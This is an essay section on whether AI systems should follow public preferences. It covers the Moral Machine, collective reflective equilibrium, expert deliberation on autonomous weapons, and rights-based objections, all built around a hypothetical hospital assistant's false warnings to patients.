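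The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine's survey of crashes "useless" for these reasons. Savulescu and colleagues, who recount his criticism, agree that strong preferences can be wrong, but they don't think moral theory can replace public opinion. Theories conflict, and they rest partly on the intuitions of philosophers, whose answers also change with the wording of a question. Relying on theory alone would risk what Savulescu and colleagues call "the tyranny of the unusual few".

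### Impartial and informed preferences

A third option is to follow what people would say if they thought about it properly. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's ordinary preferences from their ethical preferences, the ones they have when they make themselves consider everyone's interests impartially. He suggested that people imagine having an equal chance of being anyone affected.

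In the hospital case, sending the false warning to all 1,000 patients would get 30 more of them treated in time than announced overbooking would. Someone who could turn out to be any of these patients has to decide whether they would accept being lied to for an extra three percentage points' chance of timely treatment. A person who says no thinks that deceiving the 1,000 patients is worse than 30 of them not being treated in time. Under this test, someone who never misses an appointment can't favour the lie on the ground that it will frighten only other people.

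The same exercise removes much of the conflict over cars. If you don't know whether you will be the one passenger or one of the ten pedestrians, your risk of death is 1 in 11 if the car sacrifices its passenger and 10 in 11 if it protects the passenger.

*Informed* preferences are the ones people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well about them. Using these would correct the mistake of the patient who hadn't considered what happens when the lie comes out, but it wouldn't remove malice, since a well-informed bully may still want to hurt people. Harsanyi later proposed excluding antisocial preferences, such as those based on envy or sadism. That is sensible, but it requires a moral judgement that doesn't come from the preferences themselves.

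*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) discusses several attempts to "launder" preferences, meaning to remove biases and other errors from them. It argues that a record of which options someone prefers to others doesn't show which of those preferences are mistakes, so the standard for correcting them has to come from outside the record.

Whoever applies that standard has a lot of power over the result. Suppose 60 of 100 people reject the false warning and 40 accept it. A manager who wants the warning decides that 25 of its opponents answered emotionally and excludes them, leaving a 40–35 majority for lying. A critic of the warning instead finds that 15 of its supporters hadn't understood that it was false and excludes them, leaving a 60–25 majority against it.

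The critic and the manager could both say they are removing unreliable answers. But the critic can show outsiders that 15 people got a factual question wrong, while the manager can only assert that 25 people were too emotional. Filters that test whether people know the facts are therefore safer than filters that judge their attitudes. Giving the 15 people the missing information and asking them again would be better still, because otherwise nobody knows what they would have said.

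### Collective reflective equilibrium

In 1951, the philosopher John Rawls described a way for competent judges to test their moral views. Philosophers now use a version called reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and revises both until they fit together. Savulescu and colleagues adapted this for policy as collective reflective equilibrium in practice (CREP).

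In CREP, the judgements about cases come from the public. Researchers first leave out answers that depend on mood or wording, and check that the sample represents the population and that people understood the question. Where possible, smaller groups of citizens then discuss the issue. Finally, policymakers and experts compare the public's judgements with established moral theories and guidelines. The more theories and guidelines support a judgement, the stronger the case for using it. The policymakers and experts don't have to agree on a single theory, because they only need to find a defensible policy.

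Savulescu and colleagues apply this to preferences from the Moral Machine. The table shows how three theories treat those preferences. Contractualism here means choosing a rule without knowing which person in the crash you will be, much as in Harsanyi's exercise.

| Public preference | Kantian ethics, as German guidelines apply it | Utilitarianism | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Not by steering into people who weren't involved | Yes | Yes |
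| Save the young | No | Yes | Plausibly |
| Save women | No | No | No |

CREP rejects a judgement that most reasonable theories oppose, however popular it is, so the car should not favour women. Some theories, but not all, support the other two preferences, and Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for deciding such cases. They suggest that policymakers could give more weight to the theories that better match public opinion.

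The screening stage is weaker than it looks. Savulescu and colleagues consider the Moral Machine's data fairly robust because the results hardly changed with respondents' backgrounds or when the crashes were described in words instead of pictures. But respondents could not choose to treat people equally. When Bigman and Gray's first survey offered that option, about 80% of people chose to treat young and old the same. The preference for the young therefore passes the screening and has some theoretical support, although the public may not want cars to act on it.

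Savulescu and colleagues would also use small studies of real behaviour to correct large surveys. For moral questions, this assumes that what people do is a better guide than what they say. If people turned out to lie more than they say is acceptable, the correction would make the hospital's assistant less honest.

Even so, CREP could help the hospital. A Kantian would reject the false warning, a utilitarian might accept it, and a contractualist's answer would depend on whether three percentage points justify a lie. All three could probably accept announced overbooking, so the hospital could choose it without deciding which theory is correct.

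Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare CREP with referendums in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* and argue that referendums often miss the reasoning behind people's votes. Savulescu helped to invent CREP, so this isn't an independent test. According to a job announcement that Bauer (2026) posted, Singapore has since started a national research programme that is named after collective reflective equilibrium and covers AI, pandemics and other fields.

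### Better conditions for quick judgements

Cecchini and colleagues think CREP doesn't explain in enough detail how to reduce bias. They start from people's quick, confident moral intuitions and try to improve the conditions in which people form them. For example, researchers can warn respondents that the way a problem is presented may sway them, which seems to reduce that effect. To make respondents less overconfident, researchers can mention that the problem is controversial or ask them to consider the opposite answer. To weaken racial prejudice, they can show respondents pictures of admired African Americans beforehand.

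In the second step, researchers look for the reasons behind the intuitions and test them against moral theory and psychology. Some conflicts will remain. Cecchini and colleagues call a conflict reasonable if both sides have strong moral reasons, neither side's view comes from bias or self-interest, and each favours a different way for people to cooperate. One of their examples is whether self-driving technology should mainly serve public transport or private car owners. The third step leaves such conflicts to politics.

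The researchers do most of the reflecting here. Respondents give quick answers, and experts then decide what those answers mean and which are reasonable. Cecchini and colleagues say they want to take "the best from" people rather than record opinion neutrally. They acknowledge that critics may call this manipulation, or object that the researchers are assuming the values they claim to discover. They reply that some assumptions, such as respect for human dignity, are unavoidable in a liberal democracy.

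That is a fair defence of using pictures to counter racism. It wouldn't justify showing the hospital's respondents pictures of sick people waiting for scans, which could push them towards the lie. The hospital could publish the materials beforehand and ask a random half of the sample the plain question, so everyone can see how much the preparation changed the answers.

### Experts on autonomous weapons

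Another approach is to have people discuss the values at stake and then answer again. Researchers tried this online with two panels of experts on autonomous weapons. Of the 33 experts they invited, 14 took part and 12 gave usable answers. The experts came from the Dutch defence ministry, industry, research, policy and an NGO.

The experts considered an armed flying system that protects soldiers while they clear a road of explosives. It detects people behind a rock who are aiming weapons at the soldiers. Participants wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of each possible response, and ranked the responses. They then listed the values that each response would promote or threaten, discussed them, and ranked the responses again:

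| What the system does | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Warns the soldiers and does nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| Recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| Also identifies the people as opponents, with 99% confidence, and asks permission | 3 | 3 |
| Recognises the weapons and attacks on its own | 4 | 5 |
| Also identifies the people, with 99% confidence, and attacks on its own | 5 | 4 |
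| None of these is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Only two neighbouring options changed places, and most participants said they hadn't changed their ranking or hadn't meant to. The researchers suggest that the discussion may have influenced people without their noticing. But people often change their answers to close questions even when nothing has happened in between, and no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion. With 12 people, one or two changes of mind could swap two options.

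The discussion was more useful for finding out why people disagreed. A computer vision expert thought 99% confidence was too uncertain, while military participants thought it made the system more reliable. A survey would have recorded this as a difference in values, although it was partly a disagreement about what the technology can do. The researchers concede that their method is unlikely to help supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons understand each other.

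### Asking again once the system is running

People may judge a system differently once they have lived with it, so developers may need to ask them again. Li describes a proposal by Shen and colleagues, in which developers keep adjusting AI systems to people while people learn to understand the systems and step in when something goes wrong.

Feedback can also make a bad rule look acceptable. After a year of false warnings, patients may no longer expect honesty from the hospital, and the next survey would record their lower expectations as approval. The hospital should therefore also survey people in a district where no assistant has sent such warnings. Li adds that participation takes time and organisation, and some communities have less of both. Patients with three jobs will probably give less feedback than retired doctors.

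### Can a majority make a lie right?

Careful discussion may improve people's answers, but the result is still a fact about what people think. Kim and colleagues argue that facts alone can't validly support a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. "Most people think the hospital may lie" doesn't imply that the hospital may lie. Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed values would make the argument valid, but they consider that premise plainly unacceptable because some societies have condoned slavery.

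Kim and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat the Moral Machine results as moral guidance. In their view, using the results only to summarise cultural preferences avoids this mistake, although they think the Moral Machine does this badly because it left out race and ethnicity. Some researchers have used the answers to calculate a "utility" for sparing each kind of person. In moral philosophy, utility means something valuable in itself, such as happiness, but these numbers only measure whom respondents would rather save. A car that maximised them could be acting on the public's prejudices.

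Kim and colleagues propose an alternative in which ethical principles determine what would make an action right, and observation is used to check whether those conditions hold. One of their principles, generalisation, roughly requires that an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone with the same reasons did the same. If every hospital sent false warnings, patients might stop believing them, and the warnings would no longer work. A survey could help establish whether patients would stop believing them, but it wouldn't be used to decide whether generalisation is the right test.

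However, someone has to choose the principles, and thoughtful people disagree about them. Even if a hospital's ethicist had found the correct moral theory, she probably couldn't convince everyone of it, and the patients she failed to convince would still have to live under her rule. This gives the majority's view a different role. The hospital can argue as follows:

1. Reasonable people disagree about whether the hospital may send false warnings.
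2. When reasonable people disagree about how a public institution should treat them, it should follow a fair decision that they have all had a chance to influence.
3. A fair vote went against the warnings.
4. So the hospital should not send them.

The second premise is a moral claim, so the argument doesn't derive an "ought" from facts alone. It also doesn't imply that the vote made lying wrong. Someone on the losing side can accept the decision and still think it mistaken. But the first premise would fail if the vote were about whether to treat patients of one race last, because reasonable people don't disagree about that. The hospital would therefore need some moral judgement to know which questions it may put to a vote.

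### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the more basic objection that preferences are a poor substitute for values. People work out what they prefer from their values and reasons, and a record of their choices leaves those out. Suppose two patients both prefer overbooking to the false warning, one because she objects to lying and the other because she finds the threatening message stressful. If the hospital replaces the warning with a friendly lie, only the first patient will still object. The assistant couldn't have predicted this from their earlier choices, which were identical.

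Philosophers distinguish "thin" concepts such as *good* from "thick" ones such as *honest* or *cruel*, which both describe and judge an action. Li explains that the description helps us see why someone made the judgement. "I prefer plan B" is thin, while "Plan A is dishonest" gives a reason that people can discuss and a machine might apply to new cases.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked for such concepts in 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers never defined values and relied heavily on preferences instead. The sample probably exaggerates how common this is in the field, because the researchers searched among works that cite four influential papers, all closely tied to training AI on people's preferences. The finding is still worrying because developers use these training methods most.

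The complaint applies to bare comparisons more than to surveys in general, since researchers can ask for reasons. The alternative that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend also depends on asking people. They want each AI system to follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. The hospital would then ask patients what they are entitled to expect from whoever manages their appointments, instead of which plan they prefer. People may find that easier to agree on, because they already have expectations of human receptionists. If they can't agree, the hospital will still need a vote.

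### Rights and a share in the decision

The philosopher John Tasioulas thinks that adding up preferences goes wrong even if everyone is well informed. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he asks why the Romans shouldn't have fed a few Christians to the lions if enough spectators wanted to watch. He answers that people have rights that no number of preferences can outweigh. If patients have a right not to be deceived, the hospital shouldn't calculate the weight of the deception at all.

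He also argues that how a decision is made matters, as well as its result. Most of us would want the most accurate cancer diagnosis, whether from a doctor or a machine. But if a machine sentences someone to prison, something seems to be missing even if the sentence is fair, because citizens owe each other a judgement from someone who can answer for it. Similarly, a patient might object less to a misleading message if a named person had decided to send it and had to defend that decision to her.

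One reply is that people disagree about rights as much as about anything else. The patient who gets an earlier scan because of the lie may say she has a right to timely treatment. A court or a parliament can decide between the two claims, but its members will disagree too and have to vote. Tasioulas doesn't think disagreement lets anyone avoid the moral question, because how to respect people who disagree is itself a moral question, and anyone who proposes a vote has already given an answer to it.

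He also strongly defends democracy. He values taking part in decisions partly because it affirms that citizens are free and equal, and he worries that companies and officials now choose most of the values in AI systems. A survey gives people a small part in choosing those values, but the people who run it write the questions and can ignore the answers. Citizens have a larger part if they can also propose options, hear each other's arguments and vote the hospital's board out of office.

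Tasioulas mentions a poll in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI. A government that simply followed stated preferences would have to make this change, and citizens would then have fewer representatives they could vote out if they changed their minds.
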